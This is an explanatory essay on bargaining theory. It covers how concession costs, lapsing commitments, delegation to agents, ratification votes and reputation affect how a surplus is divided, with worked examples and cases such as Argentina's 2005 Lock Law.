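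Player 1 gets fewer chips because its penalty, fixed in dollars per chip conceded, is now small compared with the value of a chip. It would lose more from a week's delay than before, but backing down costs it the same. The Nash bargaining solution would still give each player 50 chips. As the penalties for backing down become very large, Dutta's game leads instead to a rule that Kalai proposed in 1977, under which the ratio of the two sides' gains stays the same however much the surplus is worth to either of them.

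In the running example with k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 100, suppose the surplus becomes three times as valuable to the impatient side but its penalty stays the same. Its k₂, measured relative to the stakes, falls to about 33, and its share falls from about half to about a quarter. It is still better off than before, because a quarter is now worth as much to it as three-quarters was. But a commitment strong enough for a minor negotiation may be too weak when more is at stake.

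### What the result takes for granted

In Dutta's game, both sides know each other's concession costs, which helps them avoid clashes. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that when costs are known and each side decides for itself whether to back down, commitment typically changes how the surplus is divided without wasting any of it. If each side knew only its own cost, the two might stick to incompatible demands by mistake.

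Dutta also assumes that a side is penalized for conceding within a round but not for making a smaller demand in the next. His example is the talks between Canada and the United States in the 1980s over the waters of the Canadian Arctic. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left it little room for compromise. In a later round, Canadian negotiators in effect retreated by sidestepping the question of sovereignty, and they did not face the same constraint.

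This assumption fits some negotiations badly. General Electric's publicity campaign made retreat embarrassing no matter how many rounds had passed. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, and later Deepal Basak and Joyee Deb, modelled that situation by letting each side make one public demand at the start and incur a penalty for any later agreement that falls short of it. Penalties in Muthoo's 1996 model also depend on a single opening demand. His formula gives the impatient side 48% when k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 100, very close to Dutta's answer. The extent to which concession costs offset impatience therefore doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, at least when both sides' costs are high.

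Neither Muthoo's model nor Dutta's includes any penalty for failing to agree, apart from delay or lost surplus. But a union leader who may lose office for accepting too little may also lose it for leading a long and fruitless strike. A penalty for deadlock makes holding out less attractive, which weakens the commitment.

Results can also depend on the order of moves. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, returned to a game in which the two sides take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit to rejecting anything below a stated share in that round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can offer what it likes. The responder knows this and commits to the largest share that the proposer would give up rather than wait for the next round. The responder therefore gets the share that the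 proposer would have got in Rubinstein's game.

Miettinen and Perea assume that both sides are equally patient. With the discount factors used earlier for Rubinstein's game, the same reasoning would give the more patient side 0.914 when it responds and 0.904 when it proposes, the reverse of its shares in Rubinstein's game. It would keep almost all of the advantage it gets from being more patient. This agrees with Dutta's result for equal concession costs, since both sides are equally able to commit here too.

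### What changes if the two sides may expect delay

The narrow ranges in the table depend on assuming that the two sides always expect to agree at once. Dutta defends this assumption for negotiators who know each other well, because they can see that delaying an agreement leaves both worse off and should be able to talk themselves out of the delay. He shows that the assumption is equivalent to renegotiation-proofness, a common requirement in game theory. Under this requirement, players may still base their demands on everything that has happened so far, but they never follow a plan if both would prefer one they expect to follow at another point in the game. The same range of splits results if each player makes the same demand every week, whatever has happened before.

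Strangers may find it harder to avoid delay. Each side might open by demanding the whole surplus because it expects, perhaps from custom, that the other will do the same. Neither can then gain by lowering its demand to fit its rival's, because it would be left with nothing. Both wait for the week in which they expect to agree. The further away that week is, the more extreme their demands usually have to be. Otherwise, one side would accept the other's terms early or make a slightly lower demand that forces the other to concede. Dutta suggests this could explain why bargainers often start far apart and soften their demands over time.

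Even a short expected delay considerably widens Dutta's bounds on the impatient side's share. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 100, that side gets between 48% and 50% if nobody expects a delay. The bounds widen to 32% and 67% if the two sides might expect to lose up to a week before they agree, and to 18% and 83% if they might expect to lose up to four weeks. If they might expect any delay that is possible in equilibrium, the bounds are about 9% and 99%. A split within these wider bounds isn't necessarily an equilibrium, but the formula no longer excludes it.

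The impatient side's guaranteed share shrinks because its threat to stick to its demand becomes less believable. It was willing to wait one week, and lose 10% of the value of its share, to avoid the penalty for backing down. If sticking to its demand might mean a five-week delay, it would lose about 41% and be much more likely to give in.

Dutta also considers an intermediate case, in which demands can change from week to week but don't depend on past demands. With the same concession costs, this limits the delay to 22 weeks. The patient side can then get no more than it could without delay, so the impatient side still gets at least 48% of the surplus. It might get as much as 70%, because a long delay makes the two sides' losses less unequal. With a one-week delay, the impatient side loses ten times as large a fraction of the value of its share as the patient side does. Over 23 weeks, the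 impatient side loses 91% and the patient side 21%, a ratio of only about four to one.

A larger share may not leave the impatient side better off if it has to wait. Receiving 70% of the surplus after ten weeks would be worth only about 24% of the surplus to it today, half of what it would get from the worst split it could agree to immediately.

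## How long a commitment must last against a patient rival

A bargainer who breaks a commitment may face a concession cost, but a commitment can also stop binding without anyone breaking it. For example, a negotiator's mandate may run out, angry voters may lose interest, or a judge may find that a contract was never enforceable. A patient rival that expects this can refuse the demand and wait, because it loses very little by waiting.

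### What waiting is worth

Suppose the impatient side has bound itself to a demand. Each week the commitment has a chance q, the lapse rate, of ceasing to bind, so it lasts 1/q weeks on average. Once it lapses, the two sides bargain freely and the patient side gets a share v. Let W be the value to the patient side today of waiting for that share.

While it waits, the patient side loses rW a week through delay, where r is its discount rate. It also has a chance q each week of exchanging W for v. The loss and the expected gain must balance, or W would not be the true value of waiting:

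rW = q(v − W)

so that

W = v × q/(q + r)

The patient side accepts any demand that leaves it at least W. The largest demand it will accept is therefore

1 − v × q/(q + r)

In the running example, v is 10/11 and r is 1%. A commitment that lasts 20 weeks on average has a lapse rate of 5% per week, so waiting is worth 10/11 × 5/6, or about 76% of the surplus, to the patient rival. The impatient side can secure only the other 24%. Against a rival as impatient as itself, it would get half the surplus without any commitment and 83% with the same 20-week commitment.

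The table shows the largest share the impatient side can secure with commitments of different lengths.

| Average life of the commitment | Against the patient side (1% a week) | Against an equally impatient rival (10% a week) |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 9% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 13% | 64% |
| 20 weeks | 24% | 83% |
| 52 weeks | 40% | 92% |
| 100 weeks | 55% | 95% |
| 1,000 weeks | 92% | over 99% |

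The fraction q/(q + r) equals 1/(1 + r × average life), so a commitment's length matters only in relation to the rival's discount rate. If the rival becomes ten times more patient, the commitment must last ten times as long to make waiting equally unattractive. To get an even split from the patient side, the impatient side needs a commitment of about 82 weeks.

Asking for too much is worse than not committing at all. If the impatient side uses a 20-week commitment to demand half the surplus, the patient side refuses, because waiting is worth 76% of the surplus to it. The impatient side must then wait for the commitment to lapse before it gets 1/11 of the surplus. Because it discounts at 10% a week, that share is worth about 3% of the surplus today, a third of what it could have had by bargaining without a commitment.

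A commitment with a fixed end date is somewhat stronger than one that could lapse at any time. If both sides know it will hold for exactly 60 weeks, the impatient side can secure half. If the end is uncertain, the commitment may lapse early, and those early weeks account for most of the value of waiting for the patient side. Even a commitment that lasts 1,000 weeks on average has nearly a 10% chance of lapsing within the first 100.

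These figures are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that both sides know the lapse rate and that the patient side can tell when the commitment has lapsed and has no commitment of its own. If both sides had commitments that could lapse, each might wait for the other's to lapse first.

This calculation also assumes a constant lapse rate, whereas real commitments tend to fail at particular moments. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz study a model in which bargaining power changes only at important events such as elections. They too find that durability matters, because power raises a side's expected payoff more the longer it is likely to last. A rival that is optimistic about the next election has a reason to wait for it.

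The result depends most on the assumption that the impatient side can't commit itself again. If it instead has an even chance of immediately making a new commitment whenever its 20-week commitment lapses, the patient side expects to gain less by waiting, and the impatient side can secure 35% instead of 24%. If the impatient side could always make a new commitment, the patient side would gain nothing by waiting for a lapse, and the series of short commitments would be as good as a permanent one.

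### Commitments that last one round

Miettinen and Perea let both sides renew their commitments, since each commitment in their game lasts for only one round. They have in mind principals who give their delegates limits for a single meeting and issue new instructions if it fails.

The two sides agree immediately and the advantage passes to the side that receives the offer, but that side can gain only what the proposer would lose by waiting for the next round. That would be the whole surplus if there were only one round and refusal led to an impasse, but it is only about one percentage point when another offer follows a week later. Losses from waiting therefore still determine the shares, and the patient side keeps about nine-tenths of the surplus whoever goes first.

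Brief commitments can still work against a more patient side that cannot commit, because the result above depends on both sides being able to. Suppose only the impatient side can commit, and does so afresh every week. When the patient side makes the offer, the commitment limits it to the value of waiting another week, and when the impatient side makes the offer, it need not offer more than that. The patient side's share is therefore 1% lower than the share it could expect a week later. If the talks could last 100 weeks, it would get about 37% of whatever it stood to receive at the end, and if they could last forever, it would get nothing.

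The order of turns also matters. Miettinen and Perea point out that if the proposer weren't certain to make the offer, they too would want to commit, in case the rival made it instead. Both sides could then be committed to incompatible demands.

### Devices that seldom work

Some commitments are doubtful from the start. On May 15, 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour law in its talks with creditors. On July 13 he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and a freer labour market, in return for an €86 billion rescue. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a government would repeatedly announce "red lines" that most observers expected it to cross.

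In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt has a small chance of succeeding, in which case the bargainer has to insist on the price. Otherwise, the bargainer is free to compromise. Neither side can see whether the other's attempt succeeded. If both compromise, they settle between the two proposals, and if both insist, there is no deal.

Suppose each side's attempt to commit succeeds 1% of the time, and two compromising sides meet exactly in the middle. Each then demands 50.5% of the surplus. A free bargainer who insists on this demand instead of compromising gains half a percentage point if the rival is also free, which happens 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the rival is bound, and insisting loses the 49.5% that the rival's demand would have left. The expected gain and loss are equal, so each side is just willing to compromise.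 If either demanded more, the other would insist. Both attempts succeed, causing an impasse, only once in 10,000 negotiations.

Tatur proves that as these chances become very small, the split depends on their ratio. If the buyer's attempts succeed 1% of the time and the seller's 0.1%, the buyer gets about ten-elevenths of the surplus. If only one side has any chance of being bound, that side can get almost all of it, provided some less plausible equilibria are ruled out. How often a device penalizes backing down also matters more than the size of the penalty, as long as there is some chance of a prohibitive one. A bargainer might therefore do better with a modest penalty that often applies than with a ruinous one that rarely applies.

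Tatur's result seems to contradict the table above, in which a short-lived commitment is of little use against a patient rival. They differ because Tatur's model leaves no time for delay. A bargainer who insists at the wrong moment loses the deal for good, so even a 1% chance of that is worth avoiding. If the patient side could refuse for a week to see whether the impatient side was really bound, it would risk only 1% of its share. The weak device would then be much less useful, unless a bargainer who wasn't bound could profitably keep pretending to be. Tatur's result therefore applies best to talks that are about to end anyway. It gives a reason for announcing red lines, but the Greek case doesn't show that they improved the final terms.

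*Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) finds that a weak commitment sometimes has no effect. In its model, a buyer makes offers to a seller until a deadline, when a fair lottery decides who makes the last offer. The seller becomes committed by refusing offers. If it later accepts less than it has refused, it incurs a penalty, and beyond a certain point it can't retreat. A representative might be in this position, since they would struggle to explain to their principal why they had turned down a better offer.

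Suppose the seller has committed to refuse anything below 0.6 of the surplus, and the penalty for accepting less equals the amount it gives up. If the seller can retreat far enough, the buyer can make a last offer of 0.3. The seller accepts, pays a penalty of 0.3 and is left with nothing, as it would be after a last offer without any commitment, even though the buyer has paid more. If the seller can give up at most a fifth of its demand, the buyer has to offer 0.48, and the seller keeps 0.36 after the penalty. With this penalty, the commitment benefits the seller only if the most it can give up is less than half of its demand.

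Without competition, even a firmer commitment may not help the seller in this model, because a sufficiently patient buyer can stop making serious offers. The seller then has nothing to refuse, and they reach no agreement until the deadline. A second buyer who values the item highly enough prevents this. That buyer expects to get nothing at the deadline and therefore makes serious offers earlier, which forces the first buyer to compete.

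### How a rival can undo a commitment

So far the rival has only waited for a commitment to lapse. It can also try to cause a lapse, and a patient rival has more time to try. In the running example, if the rival can reduce a commitment's average life from 1,000 weeks to 100, the impatient side's share falls from 92% to 55%.

Schelling explains how a seller might undo the commitment of his house buyer, who forfeits $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can threaten to sell at that price unless the third party cancels the bet, and offer a modest sum for canceling it. A third party who cares only about money should accept. The seller then knows that the buyer is free to pay up to $20,000 again.

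The bet is vulnerable because the forfeit only moves money from one person to another. If everyone with an interest in the bet can join the negotiation, they can agree to cancel it and bargain as if it had never been made. If the impatient side had a permanent commitment to half of the surplus, the patient side would pay up to 0.41 of the surplus to cancel it, since it could then expect 10/11 instead of half. The buyer can make this harder by betting with someone who is difficult to reach, or with so many people that negotiating with all of them would be too expensive. Schelling also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one.

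A rival can also dispute what the commitment means. If a union has pledged to tie wages to "productivity", the employer might show that the word has several meanings, so that members can no longer tell whether their leaders have kept the pledge. Schelling notes that such an argument hurts the committed side if it still hopes to win. Once that side has decided to make a moderate concession, however, it may welcome the argument. The employer then has to present the concession as consistent with the pledge rather than as a surrender. Otherwise conceding would damage the union leaders' reputation, and they might prefer to hold out.

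Another method is to enlarge the agenda. A union committed to a particular wage can accept less if the employer adds fringe benefits that are hard to convert into a wage. This makes agreement easier, but it weakens the union's position from the start if the employer can see that the union has this option. A committed bargainer therefore has reason to define its demand precisely and exclude other subjects from the talks. A rival without an audience of its own may also try to keep the talks secret, because the union can't stake its public reputation on terms the public never sees.

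If the commitment has already produced a deadlock, both sides want to undo the commitment. Schelling writes that they still disagree about how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome. The patient side probably has the advantage in this second negotiation, since it can reject ways out that favour its rival and keep waiting.

### Argentina's Lock Law

In early 2005 Argentina tried to make an offer to its creditors final by passing a law. It had been in default since 2001 and was offering to exchange its unpaid bonds for new ones, at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar according to the law firm Cadwalader. Bondholders who expected a better offer later had good reason to refuse. On February 2, with the exchange still open, the government sent Congress a bill intended to end that expectation. Congress passed it a week later.

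The Argentine Senate (2005) approved what became known as the Lock Law, which barred the executive from reopening the exchange to bondholders who had stayed out of it. The law also barred the state from settling with them in court or privately.

The law had an obvious weakness, which the Argentine law firm Marval described in *Exchange of foreign debt* (May 2005). It bound the executive, but Congress could change it in the ordinary way. Schelling's buyer at least had to find a third party willing to release him, whereas Argentina's government could ask its own legislature, which had passed the law at its request, to end the commitment.

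Holders of 76% of the debt accepted the offer. The law may have persuaded some of them, though others might have accepted anyway. The ban on new offers to those who refused lasted less than five years. In November 2009 the Argentine Chamber of Deputies (2009) approved a bill suspending the law until the end of 2010 at the latest, so that the government could make another offer. The bill required the new terms to be worse than those of 2005 and barred better treatment for bondholders who had sued. Congress was trying to allow a new offer while keeping the part of the commitment that mattered most for bargaining, that nobody should profit from having waited.

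After the 2010 exchange, only about 7% of the debt remained in default. In 2013 Congress suspended the Lock Law again for a third exchange, which never took place.

Some of the remaining creditors had gone to court in New York, where Argentina had agreed that bondholders could sue. One of them, NML Capital, argued that Argentina had broken a promise to rank its bonds equally with its other foreign debt. In December 2011 the court agreed, holding that the Lock Law and the 2009 law had violated the promise. Two months later it ordered Argentina to pay NML proportionately whenever it paid the creditors who had accepted the exchanges. Bruno reproduces the main rulings in *Argentina Sovereign Debt*.

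The court gave the Lock Law as one reason for such a strong order. It reasoned that an ordinary money judgment would be useless because Argentina had written its intention to defy one into law. A bargainer usually wants the clearest evidence that it will not give in. Here, that evidence helped the rival obtain an order that made holding out far more damaging. Once the order took effect in 2014, Argentina could not pay its other bondholders without also paying NML and the creditors who had sued alongside it.

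The commitment ended after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and his government reopened negotiations. In February 2016 the New York court wrote that his election had "changed everything" and that it would lift its orders if Argentina repealed the Lock Law and paid the creditors with whom it had settled. Argentina's Congress repealed the law on March 31. According to Marval's *Sovereign Debt*, the government could then offer any remaining holder the original principal plus 50%, up to the amount of any court award. Creditors covered by the New York orders could instead take 70% of their full claim, including interest.

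The creditors who refused in 2005 therefore received much better terms than the law was meant to allow, but only after 11 years. A holder of a $100 bond who took the principal plus 50% would have received $150 in 2016 instead of new bonds worth $25 to $29 in 2005. Leaving aside legal costs and the risk of never being paid, waiting was worthwhile at any discount rate below about 16% a year, or 0.3% a week. At the patient side's rate of 1% a week, $150 after 11 years would have been worth only about 50 cents in 2005, so accepting the original offer would have been much better.

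## Delegation to someone who cannot give way

Argentina's government could escape its Lock Law because the Congress that had passed it was always available to suspend it. A commitment holds better when the people who could relax it are out of reach. Schelling imagines a house buyer acting for a company whose directors have authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and, under the company's constitution, can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins without needing a bet or a show of obstinacy.

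This buyer is a delegate, someone who bargains for another party, the principal. People often hire delegates for their skill. Fershtman (2007), in *Delegated Trust*, gives the example of a lawyer whose knowledge of the law helps in a negotiation. A delegate can also help an impatient principal against a more patient rival if the delegate has instructions that the principal can't change in time, has incentives that differ from the principal's, or minds delay less than the principal does. Fixed instructions and separate incentives are commitments, but a more patient delegate isn't bound to any share and only replaces the impatient bargainer.

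### Instructions that cannot change in time

In the running example, suppose the impatient side tells its delegate to refuse anything below half of the surplus and then goes where nobody can contact it. If the talks have to end before the delegate can get new instructions, the patient side must choose between half and nothing. Schelling describes a messenger whose principal is too far away to consult before time runs out.

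If the talks can continue, the instructions bind only until the principal returns. Suppose the impatient side is a company whose board can't meet for 26 weeks. If the patient side waits for the board, it can expect 10/11 of the surplus, which is worth about 70% of the surplus to it today, so the company can secure at most 30%. Against a rival that also discounts at 10% a week, the company could secure about 96%.

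A legislature can bind a government in the same way. Schelling thought that in talks about tariffs or foreign aid, American officials who were free to make the best deal they could might concede one disputed point after another, because their foreign partners would expect them to give way rather than end the talks. If Congress has fixed the American position by law, and clearly won't reconvene in time to change it, the partners have less reason to hold out.

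Narrow instructions can also protect a delegate from threats. Schelling's example is a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars, in which one country threatens to raise an unrelated tariff as punishment. The threat is useless if the other country's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Similarly, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and lock, and a rule at Yale prevented instructors from changing a recorded grade. Software with fixed limits could serve the same purpose.

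In a post on the forum LessWrong, gwillen describes wanting a slice of pepperoni pizza in a shop that only had a more expensive kind left. The owner of a family pizzeria might sell the more expensive slice at the pepperoni price, since both would gain. The staff of a chain can't, so the customer pays the full price. As one reader replied, customers find it easier to believe that a cashier won't exceed their authority than that an owner will turn down a profitable sale.

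Delegation also causes less resentment than an open refusal to bargain. A sign saying that all prices are final might annoy customers, but most regard limits on a cashier's authority as normal. Delegation may therefore help against a rival who would rather lose the deal than give in to an obvious tactic. Another reader pointed out that customers usually can't tell which limits a firm needs to manage its staff and which it imposes to gain an advantage over customers.

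### Incentives of the delegate's own

A delegate who is free to concede may still have reasons not to. Schelling compares a motorist with an insurance company, each of which threatens to sue after an accident. Suppose a lawsuit would cost $8,000 and recover $5,000. The motorist would lose $3,000 by suing, so the other driver can ignore the threat. The insurer would lose the same $3,000, but if it backed down it might have to accept worse settlements after many later accidents. Letting the insurer handle the claim therefore makes the motorist's threat more believable.

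The principal can also create such incentives through the delegate's pay. Suppose the impatient side promises its delegate 0.02 of the surplus for any agreement that gives the impatient side at least half, and nothing for a worse one. The delegate then gains nothing by accepting 1/11. If the patient side knows about the contract and believes that nobody will change it, it offers half, and the impatient side keeps 0.48 after paying the delegate.

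A delegate who received the same fee for any agreement would gladly accept 1/11 at once. Schelling notes that bargainers may have a lot to lose from an impasse when their pay depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms. A badly designed contract can therefore leave the principal with a weaker bargainer than before.

In Schelling's example of a union that demands $2 an hour, the leaders are the members' delegates, but they create the commitment themselves by changing what the members want. They persuade the members that the company could afford the demand, and perhaps that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The leaders then can't give way without losing control of the members or losing their positions, so management faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent. Schelling admits that neither side can be sure how strong this kind of commitment is,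 and that an observer can seldom tell whether the leaders planned it.

### A more patient delegate

The impatient side could instead hand the negotiation to someone who discounts at 1% a week and receives a fixed percentage of the proceeds. Since the two bargainers would be equally patient, Rubinstein's formula would give each half.

This result resembles that of a binding demand for half, but it depends on the rival's patience. Against a rival with a discount rate of 0.1% a week, the delegate would get only 1/11, while one permanently bound to demand half would still get half. The patient delegate can accept any offer, and holds out only because he or she loses so little by waiting.

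Delegation works only if the principal stays out of the talks. If the principal could overrule the delegate, the patient side would in effect be bargaining with the impatient side again. The principal also has to agree on a fee with a delegate more patient than itself. The delegate raises the principal's share by about 0.41 of the surplus, but if the delegate took ten-elevenths of that gain as a fee, the principal would keep only about 0.04. The principal would probably do better if several patient delegates competed for the job.

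### How a ratification vote raises a negotiator's share

A legislature can limit in advance what a negotiator may accept. Under a ratification requirement, the negotiator can instead sign any agreement, but it takes effect only if the legislature or the members approve it. The rival therefore has to satisfy enough voters as well as the negotiator.

Suppose the impatient side is an association, and each member would vote against any agreement that gave the association less than that member's minimum share. These minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 of the surplus. The negotiator would accept 1/11, but only about 15% of the members would approve it. The patient side has to offer 0.3 if the agreement needs half of the votes, 0.4 if it needs two-thirds, and 0.6 if it needs all of them. A stricter voting rule helps the association because the last voter the patient side has to persuade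 has a higher minimum.

A vote makes no difference if the voters are in the same position as the negotiator. Members who discount at 10% a week and can vote on a new offer next week would approve 1/11 for the same reason the negotiator would accept it. Requiring a vote raises the share only if enough voters would refuse that offer, perhaps because they care about a principle or can't hold another vote soon.

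The rival also has to guess what the voters will approve. Suppose one legislator has the deciding vote, the legislator's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, and a rejection ends the talks for good. The patient side could guarantee approval by offering 0.6 and keeping 0.4. It does slightly better by offering 0.5, which passes five times out of six and earns it about 0.42 on average. The impatient side's expected share is also about 0.42, far more than 1/11, but one negotiation in six ends in impasse.

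### When the rival cannot see the contract

These examples assume that the rival knows the delegate's instructions or incentives. But contracts between principals and delegates are often private, and it isn't obvious that a hidden contract can influence anyone. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a hidden contract can't change the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting a delegate to act for a principal, and that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort.

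Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explain why a hidden contract can only lead to an outcome that was already a Nash equilibrium without the delegate. A rival can't adjust its behaviour to a contract it can't see, so the principal chooses one that makes the delegate respond as well as possible to whatever the rival is going to do. The rival expects this, so each side makes its best reply to the other.

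If the original game has only one Nash equilibrium and both sides move at the same time, a hidden contract changes nothing. But when the sides take turns, some Nash equilibria depend on threats, such as "half or nothing", that the impatient side wouldn't carry out itself but a delegate might. Koçkesen and Ok credit Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai with noticing that Katz's result therefore matters less in such games.

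In one example, a proposer divides $6 with a responder. The proposer can offer $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who plays in person would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder can instead hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate for refusing $1 or accepting $5. The weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either offer.

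If the proposer can see a tough contract, it offers $5. The responder gains $4, so the delegate is worth hiring if the total cost is less than that. If the proposer can see only that it faces a delegate, it has to guess whether the delegate is tough. An offer of $1 brings it $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while an offer of $5 leaves it with $1 for certain. It makes the low offer only if it thinks the chance of a weak delegate is at least one in five.

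Proposers' beliefs about whether delegates are weak or tough can be self-fulfilling. If proposers expect weak delegates, responders gain nothing by hiring them and play in person. If proposers expect tough delegates, they offer $5, and the responder has no reason to choose the weak contract. The delegate then never has to turn down money, so the instruction to refuse $1 does the responder no harm.

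Koçkesen and Ok think that proposers should expect tough delegates, because nobody would pay a weak delegate to do what they could do themselves for free. They prove that if players draw this kind of inference, a responder who can gain from delegation will hire a delegate whenever the cost is low enough, even though the contract is hidden. Their proof covers games with a limited number of moves, so it doesn't directly apply to Rubinstein's game.

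The inference is much weaker in ordinary life, where people hire delegates for other reasons. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the delegate has no special skill or information, but a union that sends a lawyer to the talks may only want legal expertise. The patient side can also hire a delegate. When both sides do so, the possible outcomes include every Nash equilibrium in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself, so delegation no longer favours the impatient side.

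Katz gives another reason why hidden contracts may still matter. The conditions for the negative result rarely hold. Principals use pay to motivate delegates and to share risk with them, and these terms may commit the delegate as a side effect. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff only for sales above a certain price, to stop them from giving discounts to friends. The same rule makes the staff harder to bargain with, and customers who know that such rules are common may expect this without seeing the contract.

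Rivals may also doubt that the delegate has any real authority. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a proposer could let a third party decide how to share a sum of money, or decide alone and falsely claim to have delegated the decision. The responder couldn't check the claim. A significant number of proposers lied. A bargainer who says that someone else has set the limits may therefore need to prove it.

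### When the principal and delegate can rewrite the contract

Even a contract that the rival has seen may not last. Suppose the impatient side's delegate has instructions to refuse less than half, and the patient side offers 1/11. The principal would rather have 1/11 than an impasse, so it has a reason to release the delegate from the instructions. If the delegate would lose a fee by accepting, the principal can share some of the gain. The patient side can foresee this and ignore the instructions. Koçkesen and Ok accept that, in their model, delegation cannot commit the principal if the principal and delegate are equally well informed and can rewrite the contract at any time without cost.

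They reply that rewriting the contract usually costs something, and may be impossible if the talks are held in private. In their $6 game, a principal whose tough delegate faces an offer of $1 would gain only that dollar by rewriting the contract. If rewriting costs at least $1, the principal has no reason to do it.

This works partly because the proposer can offer only $1 or $5. If the proposer could offer any amount and rewriting the contract cost $1, it could offer $1.01. The principal would gain a cent by paying to rewrite the contract and accepting, so the proposer would not have to offer $5. When the proposer can choose any offer, a delegate's demand is secure only if rewriting the contract costs at least as much as the delegate demands.

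Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller who can bargain with a buyer directly or send an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate the contract with the seller, but this takes time. Bester and Sákovics show that the delay preserves some of the commitment, and that the seller always gains from delegation if the players are patient enough. The gains are smaller in markets where search is more efficient, presumably because a buyer who can easily find another seller has less reason to put up with a stubborn intermediary.

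The gain may still be small against a patient rival. In the running example, suppose the delegate needs a week to get new instructions, after which the two sides bargain freely. The patient side loses only 1% of its 10/11 share by waiting, so the impatient side can raise its own share from about 9% to 10%. If new instructions took ten weeks, it could get about 18%. The time needed to get new instructions from the principal therefore matters more than the wording of the original ones.

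Differences in information can also protect a contract. Koçkesen and Ok cite earlier work by Mathias Dewatripont, and by Bernard Caillaud and colleagues, in which the principal and delegate don't know the same things when they sign. A publicly announced contract can then keep some of its force even if the two could secretly revise it before the game begins.

### Experiments with delegates

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested these ideas with an ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a single offer and the responder accepts or refuses it. Either the proposer or the responder could have a delegate, who was paid according to the outcome. Proposers kept a larger share when they used delegates, whether delegation was required or optional.

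Commitment can't explain the proposers' gain, since a proposer in this game already makes a final offer. Fershtman later suggested that responders find a low offer easier to accept from a third party, or that they hesitate to punish a greedy proposer because a refusal would also hurt the delegate. Proposers could take advantage of this by paying their delegates to make tough offers.

Responders, by contrast, could use a delegate as a commitment. Fershtman says this gave them a strategic advantage, presumably in games where the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. When the proposer couldn't see them, responders with delegates received a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers.

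Proposers in the hidden-contract games apparently didn't infer that anyone who hires a delegate must have given that delegate tough instructions. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that the results don't really fit any existing theory, but they don't regard the experiment as a test of their own theory, partly because the players chose from a different set of contracts.

Proposers may have had good reason to expect delegates to be soft. In an experiment Fershtman reported in 2007, one student could send another up to 100 points, which tripled on the way. Recipients who decided for themselves returned an average of 25% of what they received. Delegates with no stake in the outcome returned more. The average was 56% when a neutral third person on a fixed fee decided, and 35% or 42% when the delegate was described as representing the recipient, depending on whether the fee appeared to come from the recipient.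 The groups were small, with only ten pairs playing without a delegate, and returning a gift isn't the same as bargaining.

Firm instructions can prevent such generosity, but they make impasses more likely. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, in which buyers and sellers didn't know each other's values and costs. About 6% of negotiations failed when the two sides met in person, and about 15% failed when a principal had one chance to instruct a delegate. Paying the delegate a fixed fee rather than a commission made little difference, because principals who paid a fixed fee set stricter limits. Those limits were the main cause of the failures. When principals could consult their delegates four times, the side with the delegate received an even larger share, so rigid instructions can't have been the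 only source of its advantage.

In the 2022 experiment, proposers could give a delegate an exact offer, a suggestion, or an upper or lower limit. Responders knew which kind of instruction the delegate had, but not the figure. The lowest offer they would accept was about the same in every case, so knowing that a delegate had limits didn't make them noticeably more willing to concede when they couldn't see the limits.

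A visible commitment can also fail if the rival doesn't respond to it as theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. In theory, each owner should have added a sales bonus to make their manager compete more aggressively, but owners rarely did. Their choice made sense, because when only one manager had the bonus, the managers didn't behave as predicted and the bonus wasn't worth paying.

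## A reputation for stubbornness, and why patience then regains its value

A rival usually can't read a bargainer's private contracts or measure the political damage a retreat would cause, so it has to guess whether a demand is final. One clue is how long the bargainer has stuck to it. A bargainer who is free to concede may therefore gain by holding out as if committed to the demand.

In Rubinstein's game this achieves nothing, because each side knows that the other can concede at any time. Later models add a small probability that a bargainer is a stubborn type, who always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and refuses anything less. Otherwise the bargainer is flexible but can imitate a stubborn type. A bargainer's reputation is the probability that the rival assigns to the bargainer being stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) review the models based on this idea in *Reputational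 Bargaining*.

### When only one side might be stubborn

The result most favourable to an impatient bargainer comes from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory. Suppose both sides know that the patient side is flexible, while the impatient side has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type who demands 60%. Myerson showed that if they can exchange offers quickly enough, the impatient side gets about 60% even when it is flexible.

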